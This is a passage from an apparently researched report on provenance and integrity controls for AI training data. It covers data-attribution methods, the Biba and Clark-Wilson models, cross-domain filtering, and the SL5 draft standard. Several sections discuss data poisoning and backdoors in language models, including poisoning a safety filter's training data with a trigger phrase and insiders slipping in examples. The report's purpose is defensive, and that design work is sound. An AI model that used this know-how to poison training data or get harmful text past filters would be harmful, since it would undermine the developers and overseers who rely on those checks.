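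In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) worked backwards through every training step to calculate how each example affected the final output. On Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, their method scored 0.97, close to perfect, when they removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. They kept the starting weights and data order fixed because otherwise two runs on identical data would differ, and no method could trace that difference to the data.

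*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on the same task, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC again did far better than the others. SOURCE, which approximates the training history from a few checkpoints, came second.

| Method | Model and data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.98 |
| SOURCE (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.39 |
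| EK-FAC (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.26 |
| TrackStar (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.18 |
| STRIDE (Dagli and colleagues) | 1.38 billion weights, pretraining on 18.2 billion tokens | 0.17 |

STRIDE learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. Its score of 0.17 was the best Dagli and colleagues obtained for pretraining at that size, but it is a weak correlation. Their training set was about a thousandth the size of the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super.

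MAGIC is accurate but takes a lot of compute, since it works back through training again for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to share that work among many outputs. On a small GPT-2-style model, its method reached 39% of MAGIC's score when limited to 50 passes.

A high score for random removals also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked documents contain what an investigator needs. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences that supported a fact or a grammatical pattern, retrained the model, and kept only the cases where the retrained model no longer gave the right answer. They then checked whether the attribution methods could find the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern, the removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten results. For facts, the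 best figure was 35%, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, many of the results mentioned only Paris or only France. Some of these may have helped the model learn the answer, so they are not all mistakes. But such results would be of little use to someone looking for the page that taught the model a false claim.

Attribution is already useful for finding a broad set of influential text. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, including text about biological hazards, and used the attribution method MAGIC to find which tokens had improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and retraining raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

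### A behaviour with thousands of sources

Suppose 5,000 near-identical pages state that gardeners should prune apple trees in May, and a model repeats this advice. As a simple illustration, let the probability that it does so be

p(n) = n / (n + 50),

where n is the number of such pages in the training data. The probability rises quickly at first and then levels off.

| Pages removed | Pages left | Chance that the model repeats the advice |
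|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 99.01% |
| 1 | 4,999 | 99.01% |
| 100 | 4,900 | 98.99% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 98.04% |
| 4,950 | 50 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

Removing any one page lowers the chance by 0.0002 percentage points, far less than the random variation between training runs. An investigator who tested the pages one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The 5,000 individual effects add up to about 1 percentage point, but the pages together account for all 99. Most attribution methods assume that individual effects add up, so they would badly underestimate the group's effect.

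Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two tracing methods missed more of the source documents when many documents stated the same fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive invented names.

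Tracing is difficult partly because the gradient for a word shrinks as the model assigns it a higher probability. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient under the usual loss is 1% of what it would be under an alternative loss that avoids this shrinkage. The words that state a well-learned fact may therefore contribute little to a document's score, while the rest of the document adds noise. Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

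They also tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. With TRAK, the model's factual accuracy fell by 40%, up from 8% with the old loss. The new loss helps find more of the documents behind a fact, but an investigator still has to remove them as a group to learn their combined effect.

### What a lineage record adds

With a complete lineage record, an investigator can look up whether a document was in the training data instead of inferring it from the model's probabilities. The record also shows how often the training program used the document, so the investigator knows how clear a trace to expect.

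A fuller provenance record also makes text matches more useful. OLMoTrace can already show the web address for most pretraining documents, and a fuller record could also show which matching documents share an origin. In the pruning example, it could show that all 5,000 pages came from one template, or that one person supplied them, so the investigator would know to treat them as a group.

Saved checkpoints and the exact data order matter most for causal attribution. Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE need the training history, so an investigator with only the final weights has to rely on weaker methods. Nobody has yet used MAGIC on the pretraining of a large model, but a developer that keeps these records could use it on a fine-tuning run today.

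The developer can also use the record to decide what to remove. Suppose a model becomes hostile after post-training on data from 40 suppliers. Testing every conversation separately would be impractical, but the developer can retrain without one supplier's data at a time, which takes 40 short runs. If only one supplier is responsible, the developer can leave out half of the remaining candidates in each run and find the source in about six runs. This shortcut can fail if two suppliers provided similar examples, because either set may be enough to produce the behaviour. A record of where the examples originally came from could help the developer spot the connection and remove both sets together.

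## How classified networks control what they admit

Finding and removing bad data after training is slow and sometimes fails, so developers would rather keep it out. Militaries and intelligence agencies have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, because they need to bring maps, news reports and software updates from outside onto the networks that hold their secrets. They rely on formal rules about who may read and change each file, machines that inspect incoming data, and checks on staff and suppliers. They wrote the earliest rules to stop secrets getting out rather than to stop bad data getting in.

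### Rules for secrecy

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules in the 1970s at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In their model, every program and file has a secrecy level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. Two rules apply:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is the same as its own or lower.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is the same as its own or higher.

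Information in a classified network can move only from lower classification levels to higher ones. A top-secret program can read an unclassified weather report, but it cannot copy a secret into an unclassified file, even if an attacker wrote the program.

The Bell-LaPadula rules don't keep false information out of a top-secret file. An unclassified program may write to that file, since doing so reveals no secrets. A system can add a rule forbidding such writes, but an attacker can still put a false weather report in an unclassified file and wait for a top-secret program to read it.

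### Biba's rules for integrity

Kenneth Biba set out rules for this second problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes that needs more than one level. Its secrecy level has to be low because many people need to read it, but very few people should be able to change it because military planners depend on it in an emergency.

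Biba therefore gave every program and file a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage could do. Writing I(x) for the integrity level of x, the strictest version has these rules:

- A program may read a file only if I(program) ≤ I(file).
- A program may write to a file only if I(file) ≤ I(program).

If a program copies information from file A to file B, the rules together require I(B) ≤ I(program) ≤ I(A). The same is true of every later copy, so information can never reach a file with a higher integrity level than the file it started in.

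Secrecy and integrity need separate labels, as Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes on the two models. If one label covered both, a program could read only files whose level was neither higher nor lower than its own, and nothing could move between levels.

The strict version puts many useful files off limits. Biba's low-water-mark version lets a program read anything, but the program then drops to the level of what it has read:

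new I(program) = min(I(program), I(file)).

Suppose a planning program starts at level 3, the highest. It can read the level 3 route database and still update the level 3 convoy schedule. If it then reads an anonymous level 1 report about a blocked road, it falls to level 1 and can no longer change the schedule. Staff have to restart it to restore its level. MITRE describes this behaviour as "rather disagreeable", because a program can accidentally stop itself from doing its job.

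| Version | What happens when a program reads lower-integrity data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The system refuses | Many files are off limits |
| Low-water mark | The program drops to the data's level | The program may be unable to finish its work |
| Ring | Nothing | The program has to check its own input |
| Audit | The system records a lower "corruption level" but blocks nothing | Bad data can still spread |

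In the audit version, any file the program later changes takes on the lower level. The convoy schedule would then be marked 1, so an officer could see that level-1 information may have influenced it. That rating is a worst case, since the program may have ignored the road report.

All four versions depend on someone assigning the right levels at the start. In Biba's sense, a program has integrity if it still behaves as its creator intended, whether or not the creator's standard was good. Biba also saw that access rules can't stop a program from using data prepared by a malicious program unless the system identifies "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of that data each time.

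### Clark and Wilson's rules for upgrading data

A network that never raised the integrity level of outside data could make little use of it. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney proposed a way to raise that level, based on how businesses prevent fraud and error. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the workshop that their paper prompted that October.

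Clark and Wilson use the term constrained data for any data the system must keep correct, such as an account balance. Only approved programs, which they call transformation procedures, may change it. Someone must first certify that each procedure leaves valid data valid. Separate integrity checks confirm that the data is valid at a given moment.

The system keeps a list of who may run which procedures on which data. Whoever writes the list must divide duties so that nobody can carry out a sensitive task alone. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure also writes enough detail to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

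Everything else, including whatever a user types, is unconstrained data. A certified procedure must either upgrade it to constrained data or reject it, and must do so safely for any input.

A hospital pharmacy could apply these rules to its stock ledger:

1. The ledger shows 400 vials of a drug, and a pharmacist orders 100 more.
2. The supplier emails a delivery note for 100 vials. The note is unconstrained data.
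3. A storekeeper, who has no authority to place orders, counts the vials and enters the number.
4. A certified procedure compares the order, the note and the count. They agree, so it changes the ledger to 500 and logs the names of both employees.
5. Staff use 60 vials that day. In the evening, the integrity check confirms that 400 + 100 − 60 equals the 440 on the shelf.

The procedure would have rejected the note if it had listed 1,000 vials, but every number would have matched if the supplier had put the wrong drug in correctly labelled vials. The pharmacy would have to test the contents to discover the mistake, and the certified procedure does not include such a test.

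### How data crosses the boundary

A classified network can admit outside data through a cross-domain solution, a system that inspects data and passes it between networks with different levels of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives the example of bringing public data into a secret analysis system.

The agency's main guide, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), recommends blocking everything by default and admitting only data that meets rules set in advance. Under its recommendations, a report from outside might go through these steps:

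1. The system confirms who sent the file and checks that it came from an expected source.
2. It scans the file for known malware, and may open it on an isolated machine to see what it does.
3. It takes the file apart, along with any files embedded in it, removes whatever does not fit the format's specification, and builds a clean file from the rest.
4. It compares the new file with a schema, which is a description of what data of that kind should look like.
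5. It sends the file through a one-way device and logs the transfer.

The one-way device is usually a data diode. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector, so no signal can travel back. Ordinary internet connections need replies to confirm that data has arrived, so the system ends the connection on one side and sends the data across the diode by a method that needs no replies.

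Malware that gets through an inward-facing diode cannot send secrets back through it. The diode does not examine the data, so the filters around it have to do that.

Rebuilding a file works well against hidden programs because it can remove or disable them without anyone having to recognise them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends changing the underlying data while keeping the information people need, so a false statement in the text would survive. Rebuilding also invalidates the author's signature, so the system would have to check the signature first and then sign a record linking the original file to the rebuilt one.

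Guards, the components that filter messages at the boundary, work best on fixed formats. Suppose each message from a ship contains the ship's name, the time, and the ship's latitude and longitude. A guard can reject any message that has an extra field or gives a latitude of 95 degrees, since latitude stops at 90. It will pass a false but plausible position unless it can compare the position with another source. Free text is much harder to check because almost any sentence fits the format.

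Human reviewers can judge meaning, but they are slow and, without technical help, poor at finding hidden content. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they get worse as files become longer or more frequent, so it wants anyone who approves a release to know the subject well.

Australia's rules for moving data by hand are stricter about leaks than about bad input. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require staff to scan every import for malicious and active content, and to quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. For an export from a secret or top-secret system, a trustworthy source must review, authorise and digitally sign the data. Staff must then validate the signature and search the text for keywords. The guidelines do not require signed approval for an import that passes its scan.

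The same guidelines require a log of every transfer, whether it uses a cross-domain solution or a USB drive. Ideally the log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where it came from, where it went, when, how and why. Staff must check the full logs for secret and top-secret systems at least once a month. Recording the reason for a transfer is useful because an investigator can then ask whether the employee needed the file.

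Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now recommends that organisations look at the whole path data takes, rather than rely on a single machine at the boundary (*Cross domain approach and architecture*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency describes this path as a pipeline in which each step adds confidence in the data, and is phasing out its older designs for import and export.

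### Checks on people and suppliers

A government investigates people's backgrounds before clearing them to see secrets up to a certain level. Staff also need a work-related reason to see particular information. MITRE proposed using clearances as a guide to integrity as well, reasoning that a person who can keep a secret is unlikely to sabotage data. But a clearance covers only the employee who brings in a file, not the file's author, who may be unknown.

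Two-person control requires two authorised people to complete a sensitive action together. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to commit sabotage, about one randomly chosen pair in a million would consist of two saboteurs. The real protection is weaker because the second person may approve the action without looking closely. Two honest people may also believe the same forged document.

The people who run the security systems are the hardest to control. The US National Research Council's *Information Assurance for Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2010) notes that researchers had done little to protect security systems from their own administrators, although designers of critical weapons include safeguards against a single insider. It cites a 2008 case in which an administrator took control of San Francisco's computer systems and locked out all the other administrators.

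For suppliers, US agencies use SR-4, a control in NIST's catalogue of security measures, Special Publication 800-53. The control, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance*, requires organisations to "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of the systems, components and associated data they select. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, defines provenance as the history of an item's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, so it covers lineage as well as origin. NIST also wants organisations to prevent unauthorised changes to the provenance records themselves.

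Four optional additions to SR-4 cover identifying who is in the supply chain, tracking items through it, confirming that the items are genuine and unaltered, and checking what they are made of. The organisation chooses which items the control covers, so it could meet the control by tracking its hardware and ignoring the documents it imports.

### Evaluation and accreditation

An agency needs assurance, meaning evidence that a control works as intended. Independent evaluators test a product against its maker's claims. In a step called accreditation, an official then decides whether a particular network may use the product and accepts the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a risk assessment for one cross-domain solution does not automatically apply to another, even if they share components.

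MITRE sets three requirements for any mechanism that controls access: it must check every access, unauthorised people must be unable to alter it, and someone must be able to prove that it follows the policy. The third is far easier to meet with a simple device. The Australian control *ISM-1158* requires a high-assurance evaluation for evaluated diodes that allow only one-way traffic between secret or top-secret networks and other networks. But the Australian Signals Directorate says that an entire cross-domain solution is unlikely to go through its programme for such evaluations. Agencies therefore have stronger evidence for the diodes, which don't inspect content, than for the filters that do.

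High assurance has also been slow and expensive. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of evaluation classes. The highest, A1, required formal proofs about a product's design. In *TCSEC*, Smith (2013) describes working on a product intended for A1. Whenever the team found a flaw in the specification, design or software, it had to correct all the affected documents and repeat the analysis. The team completed the proofs, passed its tests and shipped the product, but never finished the A1 evaluation. By then the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to pay for the process again.

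That is one engineer's recollection, but it fits the wider history. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, written in 2005 and published on Smith's own website, says systems that held secrets of several levels on one machine rarely gave military and intelligence customers the security they wanted. High costs and a small market also kept the technology out of commercial products. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a cross-domain solution to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size, partly because it needs cleared specialists and a secure supply chain.

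### Known failures

In 2008 malware spread through both classified and unclassified US military networks. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the official account that it came from an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives in response. A diode or guard elsewhere on the network could not have inspected the drive, because plugging it in created a new connection that bypassed both.

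An air gap is the physical separation of a network from all others. The Australian Signals Directorate says that anyone who carries a drive across the gap temporarily removes that separation. Staff who maintain an isolated network still have to bring in updates, so they cannot avoid this risk entirely.

Two of the largest known leaks came from people with clearances. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for NSA, gave a large collection of its documents to journalists in 2013. NSA then announced that certain administrator actions would require two people. Both cases suggest that a clearance is not enough, but they involved copying files, so they don't show how well the agencies would have detected changes to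 them.

The public record probably understates sabotage more than it understates leaks. Manning's and Snowden's leaks became public because newspapers published the documents, whereas an agency that discovers an altered database may classify its findings. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, became public only after it had spread to computers elsewhere. Agencies don't publish how many attacks they have stopped or missed, so outsiders can't calculate how often their controls succeed.

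The known cases show that removable media and trusted staff can defeat an otherwise isolated network. Decades of use also show that large organisations can run these controls, at some expense. This record is much weaker evidence that the controls keep out false information, because a guard can work perfectly for years and still admit any false statement that is correctly formatted.

People with long experience of these networks did not consider the problem solved. The US Department of Homeland Security's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* (2009) listed provenance among eleven hard problems. A council whose members included the CIA and NSA had already put it on a list of eight in 2005. In 2010, the National Research Council wrote that automatically determining whether code was malicious remained an open research problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,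 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, describes the reliable detection of hostile content in similar terms.

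## Applying classified-network practice to model training

AI developers may soon train models on networks much like the ones that hold military secrets. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is writing a security standard that companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. In the group's first draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose training models on a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow US rules for intelligence facilities. This would make models much harder to steal, but training data would still have to come in from outside. Like a guard on a classified network, the developer would have to decide what to let in, but the data would be billions of pages of free text rather than ship positions.

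### Incoming data in the SL5 draft

The draft adds guidance to 43 controls in NIST's catalogue, five of which deal with the contents of incoming data. AC-4, the control on information flow, requires all external data to go first to a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Data that passes screening may move to those systems, and data that fails stays in quarantine.

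Moving the data should be easy. Olmo 3's final training mix, at about 24 terabytes, would cross a one-way link of 10 gigabits a second in under five and a half hours. Deciding where to clean the text is harder. Ordinary filters and duplicate removal discard most of what a crawler collects, so a developer would want to run them in the staging area and screen only what remained. Those programs would then be processing unscreened files, and an attacker who took over one of the programs could alter good text or falsify its record.

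Under AC-4(15), the developer screens for "adversarial content", which includes poisoned data and text designed to defeat a model's safety training. The control covers anything a model might process, from training data and test questions to code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. The extra computing is tolerable. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and six to train on one, so screening text with a 1-billion-weight model would take about 5% of the computing needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on the same text.

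The main problem is the accuracy of the checks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the attackers the standard is meant to stop. They still require staging, and they tell developers to invest in better detection. Staging is useful because it stops staff from bypassing the checks and gives the developer one place to record everything that arrives, but it doesn't make the checks more accurate.

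AC-4(9) requires people to review data that the software flags, finds ambiguous or fails to process. The developer may have them review all of it or only a sample large enough to show how well detection works. The control covers only quarantined data, although the draft's overview suggests that all external data waits for human review. Reviewers who see only this data will learn a lot about false alarms but very little about what the software missed.

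The guidance on SI-3, which covers malicious code, treats poisoned training data as a kind of malware. The developer keeps samples of attacks for study and records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can scan old data again when detection improves. This is the closest the draft comes to a lineage record. It is a good idea, though every new scan of the whole dataset would take about as much computing as the first.

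AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise sensitive actions. Developers choose which actions this covers, and the draft emphasises those involving protected models and the cryptographic keys that guard them, but doesn't mention changes to training data. A company could therefore meet this control while letting a single engineer replace a file of post-training examples. Adding dataset changes to the actions covered would be simple and would address one of the easier ways for an insider to influence a model.

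### No guidance on provenance

The draft's supply-chain chapter deals mainly with hardware and its suppliers. The nine controls it covers do not include SR-4, the control on provenance. Thiergart and colleagues updated the standard on 4 June 2026, but it remains at version 0.1 with 43 controls. *Open Questions*, a page of the updated version, still includes the question of whether anyone can reliably detect adversarial content.

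The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so the omission does not mean that the group considers provenance unimportant. Later versions will build on existing government requirements. A developer could also adopt SR-4 directly from NIST's catalogue.

Provenance records also need to start early. The task force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can put up a secure building in advance and move in later, but it has to record where data came from when the data arrives. If it started keeping records only when it switched to SL5 in 2028, it could not recover the names of people who wrote training examples in 2026, or the addresses of duplicate pages it had thrown away. Any new model trained on that data would have the same gap in its record.

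Some of the hardware guidance would work for data. Thiergart and colleagues compare external data to hardware components, since both can carry attacks from further up the supply chain. They ask developers to list suppliers by importance, hold subcontractors to the same terms as contractors, and inspect critical parts before use. A developer could apply the same practices to a company that hires people to write example answers. The contract could require a stable identifier for every writer, including those who work for subcontractors.

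The staging rule also does not cover data created inside the network, because it applies only to external data. A model running there could write billions of synthetic examples that never pass through staging. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to a later version.

### Controls in other proposals

Banerjee and Aarne pay more attention to stored data. They suggest write-once drives, which prevent files from being overwritten, and approval by several people for any change to a dataset. Keeping copies in different places and rehashing them at intervals would expose tampering. The developer would log every filter and transformation, record each web page's address and capture time, and note which model wrote each synthetic example. They want similar evidence for data from outside suppliers, such as auditable custody records, but say researchers still have to work out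 how a supplier could provide it credibly.

None of this would help with a page that was already harmful when it arrived, so Banerjee and Aarne also want to protect the filters. Developers would keep the filters' workings secret, require several people to approve changes, and plant known harmful samples to test them. Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of a certain kind of sample. If the developer plants 1,000, about ten should get through, so 50 would be a strong sign that something had changed. The developer must then remove the ones that got through. A thousand poisoned documents is more than enough to create a simple backdoor, so the developer needs a reliable list of the planted samples before running the test.

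NIST's drafts put more emphasis on records. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) calls for custody records that follow data from its arrival "to its ultimate influence on a model's weights". Developers can already record which training step used a document. But no method yet accurately measures a document's influence in the pretraining of a large model, so nobody could fully meet this requirement as written.

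Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to approve critical actions, but their example is the release of a model rather than a change to its data. They leave personnel and supply-chain security to a related project. Their guidance is voluntary and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts.

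A separate NIST project is adapting the agency's control catalogue to AI. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposed controls including SR-4 and one that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The outline is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, for example to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. Restricting inputs to trusted sources makes sense for a factory's sensors but would rule out most of the web. NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers and expects to finish the series in 2027. It does not require organisations to use any of the series.

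| Measure | SL5 draft | Banerjee and Aarne | NIST drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staging area | Required | Not proposed | Isolation in some cases |
| Screening for harmful content | Required | Proposed | Input checks proposed |
| Several approvers for data changes | Left to the developer | Proposed | Approval for critical actions |
| Record of sources | No guidance | Proposed | Proposed |
| Log of processing | Detector versions only | Proposed | Proposed |
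| Record of the model behind synthetic data | No guidance | Proposed | No guidance |
| Planted test samples | No guidance | Proposed | No guidance |

The proposals fit together fairly well. A developer could combine the staging area from the SL5 draft with Banerjee and Aarne's storage and approval rules, and use SR-4 as the formal requirement for records. None of the three includes a trial on a real training pipeline.

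### Defence requirements and classified training data

US defence rules already cover the computers that would hold classified training data. *SL5 Control Catalog* describes Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. The standard combines the strictest federal baseline for cloud services with controls for national security systems and for classified information. These rules govern who can reach a system and how its operators protect it, so a system could meet them all and still hold a false or poisoned document.

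The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, but the law does not prescribe a particular provenance record.

The Pentagon reportedly plans to have AI models train on classified data. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a training program that reads secret documents may write only to files marked secret or higher, so the finished weights and every saved checkpoint would be secret too. Staff without clearance could not use the model, even for unclassified work.

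Classification would not make the data more trustworthy. Intelligence agencies collect propaganda, intercepted messages and reports from unreliable informants, so their archives contain a lot of text by hostile authors. Good records should at least show which agency collected each item and how reliable its analysts thought it was. But if the developer starts from a commercial model, the new model also inherits whatever the commercial one learned from the web.

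### The integrity level of a trained model

Biba's rules explain why careful handling after collection cannot make up for an unknown origin. Suppose a developer rates anonymous web pages as level 1 and its own checked post-training examples as level 3. Under the low-water-mark rule, a training program that reads both ends at

min(1, 3) = 1,

and the weights it writes can be no higher. Further training on level 3 data doesn't help, because reading a file can only lower a program's level. A model pretrained on web text therefore stays at level 1 for good.

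The model's low rating, level 1, also spreads to any code or synthetic data it writes, and to any program that reads that output. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained partly on conversations with chatbot users, so it would also be level 1, as would the dataset it helped to select.

This is a worst-case rating, so a level 1 model may be harmless. Since nearly every large language model would get the same rating, it does not help in choosing between them. It is more useful for limiting what a model may do. A level 1 program should not be able to change a level 3 file on its own authority. That is a good reason to monitor models in use and confine them to narrow tasks, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

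Clark and Wilson's rules allow an upgrade only through a procedure certified to handle any input safely. No filter for harmful text is close to this standard, but some steps in a data pipeline could meet it. For example, a program that compares hashes with a signed list has a job precise enough for evaluators to check that the program does it correctly.

Whether training data is harmless depends partly on the model being trained. In the subliminal learning experiments, lists of numbers changed one model's preferences and had almost no effect on another, so anyone certifying those lists as harmless would have to specify which model will be trained on them.

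Test results also cover only the attacks that evaluators tried. Evaluators would have to test about 30,000 examples of a given attack without a miss to be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Thiergart and colleagues list the testing and certification of these detectors as an open question.

Banerjee and Aarne propose getting better evidence by having specialist firms try to poison models on copies of a company's training systems. The firms would start with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then have less of both in each round. The results would show how strong the defences need to be. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining attacks this way, because the poison has to survive all later training before anyone can tell whether it worked.

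Sometimes a developer can certify a model's output instead of its data. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can accept or reject it regardless of what text the model was trained on. Ordinary software is harder to certify, since tests cover only some of the situations in which a program will run. No such checker exists for intelligence summaries or policy advice.

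### How much work human review would take

People could check the documents that the filters flag, but there would be many of them. Suppose a web dataset contains 10 billion documents and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10 million. Spending one minute on each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

Now suppose 25,000 of the documents are harmful and the filter catches 99% of them. It flags 24,750 harmful documents along with the 10 million harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 400 harmless documents for every harmful one.

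| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Years of work for one reviewer | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 833 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 83 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 8.3 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.8 | 20% |

A large company could afford 83 years of review work, which 500 reviewers would finish in about two months. But it would get little for the money, because the reviewers never see the 250 harmful documents that the filter missed, and those are enough for a simple backdoor.

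Review could make things worse. If reviewers mistakenly released 1% of the harmful documents they saw, about 250 more would enter the training set, doubling the number that got through. The real error rate may be higher, because reviewers do worse as the volume grows, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and poisoned text can look ordinary.

For web text, the developer would do better to discard everything the filter flags and have people read a sample of it. One person could read 10,000 flagged documents in about a month and would expect to find around 25 harmful ones. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the filter is right and to study the attacks it catches. The sample would also show whether the false alarms fall mainly on one useful subject.

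### Strict records for small, influential datasets

Review works much better on a small dataset. Having two people read each conversation in a post-training set of 50,000, at five minutes per reading, would take a little over four years of combined work, or about two months for a team of 25. This becomes impractical as the set grows. A million conversations would take 83 years of work, as much as reviewing the false alarms from the web.

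This suggests a tiered design, in which a developer keeps strict custody of small, influential datasets and makes weaker claims about web text. The strict tier would include post-training examples and the ratings people give to answers, since a model trained on those ratings may then score millions of answers. It would also include the data used to train filters. An attacker would need about 25,000 attempts to get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of them, but only 250 attempts if the attacker could train the filter to let through any page containing a certain phrase.

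That last danger is plausible but untested. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for research into whether backdoors survive the training used to build safety classifiers. Protecting the filter's training data takes few resources, so a developer need not wait for the answer.

An example would enter the strict tier as follows:

1. The supplier submits it with an identifier for the person who wrote it, or the name of the model and the prompt.
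2. The developer hashes the example and its record on arrival and puts both in write-once storage.
3. Someone who did not write or submit the example reviews it and signs an approval.
4. Anyone who wants to change it creates a new version, gives a reason and gets a second approval.
5. The training program reads only examples on the signed manifest.

For web text, the developer would claim only that a page came from a certain crawl, that certain programs processed it, and that the developer can find and remove it. It would not claim to know who wrote the page or whether it was safe. The developer could support these claims with records that are already practical to keep.

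| Attacker | Strict tier | Web tier |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who publishes harmful pages | Little access, unless web text or user feedback enters the set | Filters may catch the pages |
| Dishonest supplier | Review may catch the examples, and the record makes them easy to remove | The developer can compare pages with a public crawl |
| Intruder who changes stored files | New hashes expose the change | New hashes expose the change |
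| Employee who adds bad examples | A second person must approve, and the log names both | A second person must approve changes to filters |
| AI system in the pipeline | The record names the model, and a person approves its work | The record covers the developer's own models but not the authors of web pages |

The biggest weakness is that harmful data can still enter through the web tier and its effects can remain in the finished model. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining that survived clean post-training, although the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with far fewer documents did not survive. Strict custody of post-training data may therefore help against small attacks by outsiders, but a developer cannot count on it to clean a model that has already learned something harmful.

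The design removes the easiest attacks, which come from insiders. An insider who knows the filters can do a lot of damage with a thousand well-chosen post-training examples, while an outsider has to get enough pages past filters they may never have seen. This makes the design worthwhile even if the outsider's route stays open.

Data must also keep its rating when it moves between tiers. If a developer asks a model to turn web pages into practice questions for post-training, the questions are still partly the work of strangers. The audit version of Biba's model suits this case because it records the lower level without blocking anything. Reviewers could then give those questions more attention than ones written by known staff.

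### Speed, vetting and control of the filters

Many developers will object that these measures would slow them down. Banerjee and Aarne accept that several of their measures would greatly reduce productivity, and they think this keeps companies from adopting them. The SL5 draft is stricter in places. For example, it bans interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive models, so engineers would have to test and sign every program before running it there. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, unless companies change course, they will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems automate AI research.

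The strict tier takes much less reviewer time if reviewers approve examples in batches. A set of 50,000 conversations in batches of 400 needs 125 approvals, which would take about 63 hours at half an hour each. Half an hour is long enough to check a batch's source and read a few examples, but not all 400. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle this way, because a model produces new training data continuously and nobody can approve each batch in advance. The developer could instead apply the strict rules to the tasks and the scoring program, and log the rest.

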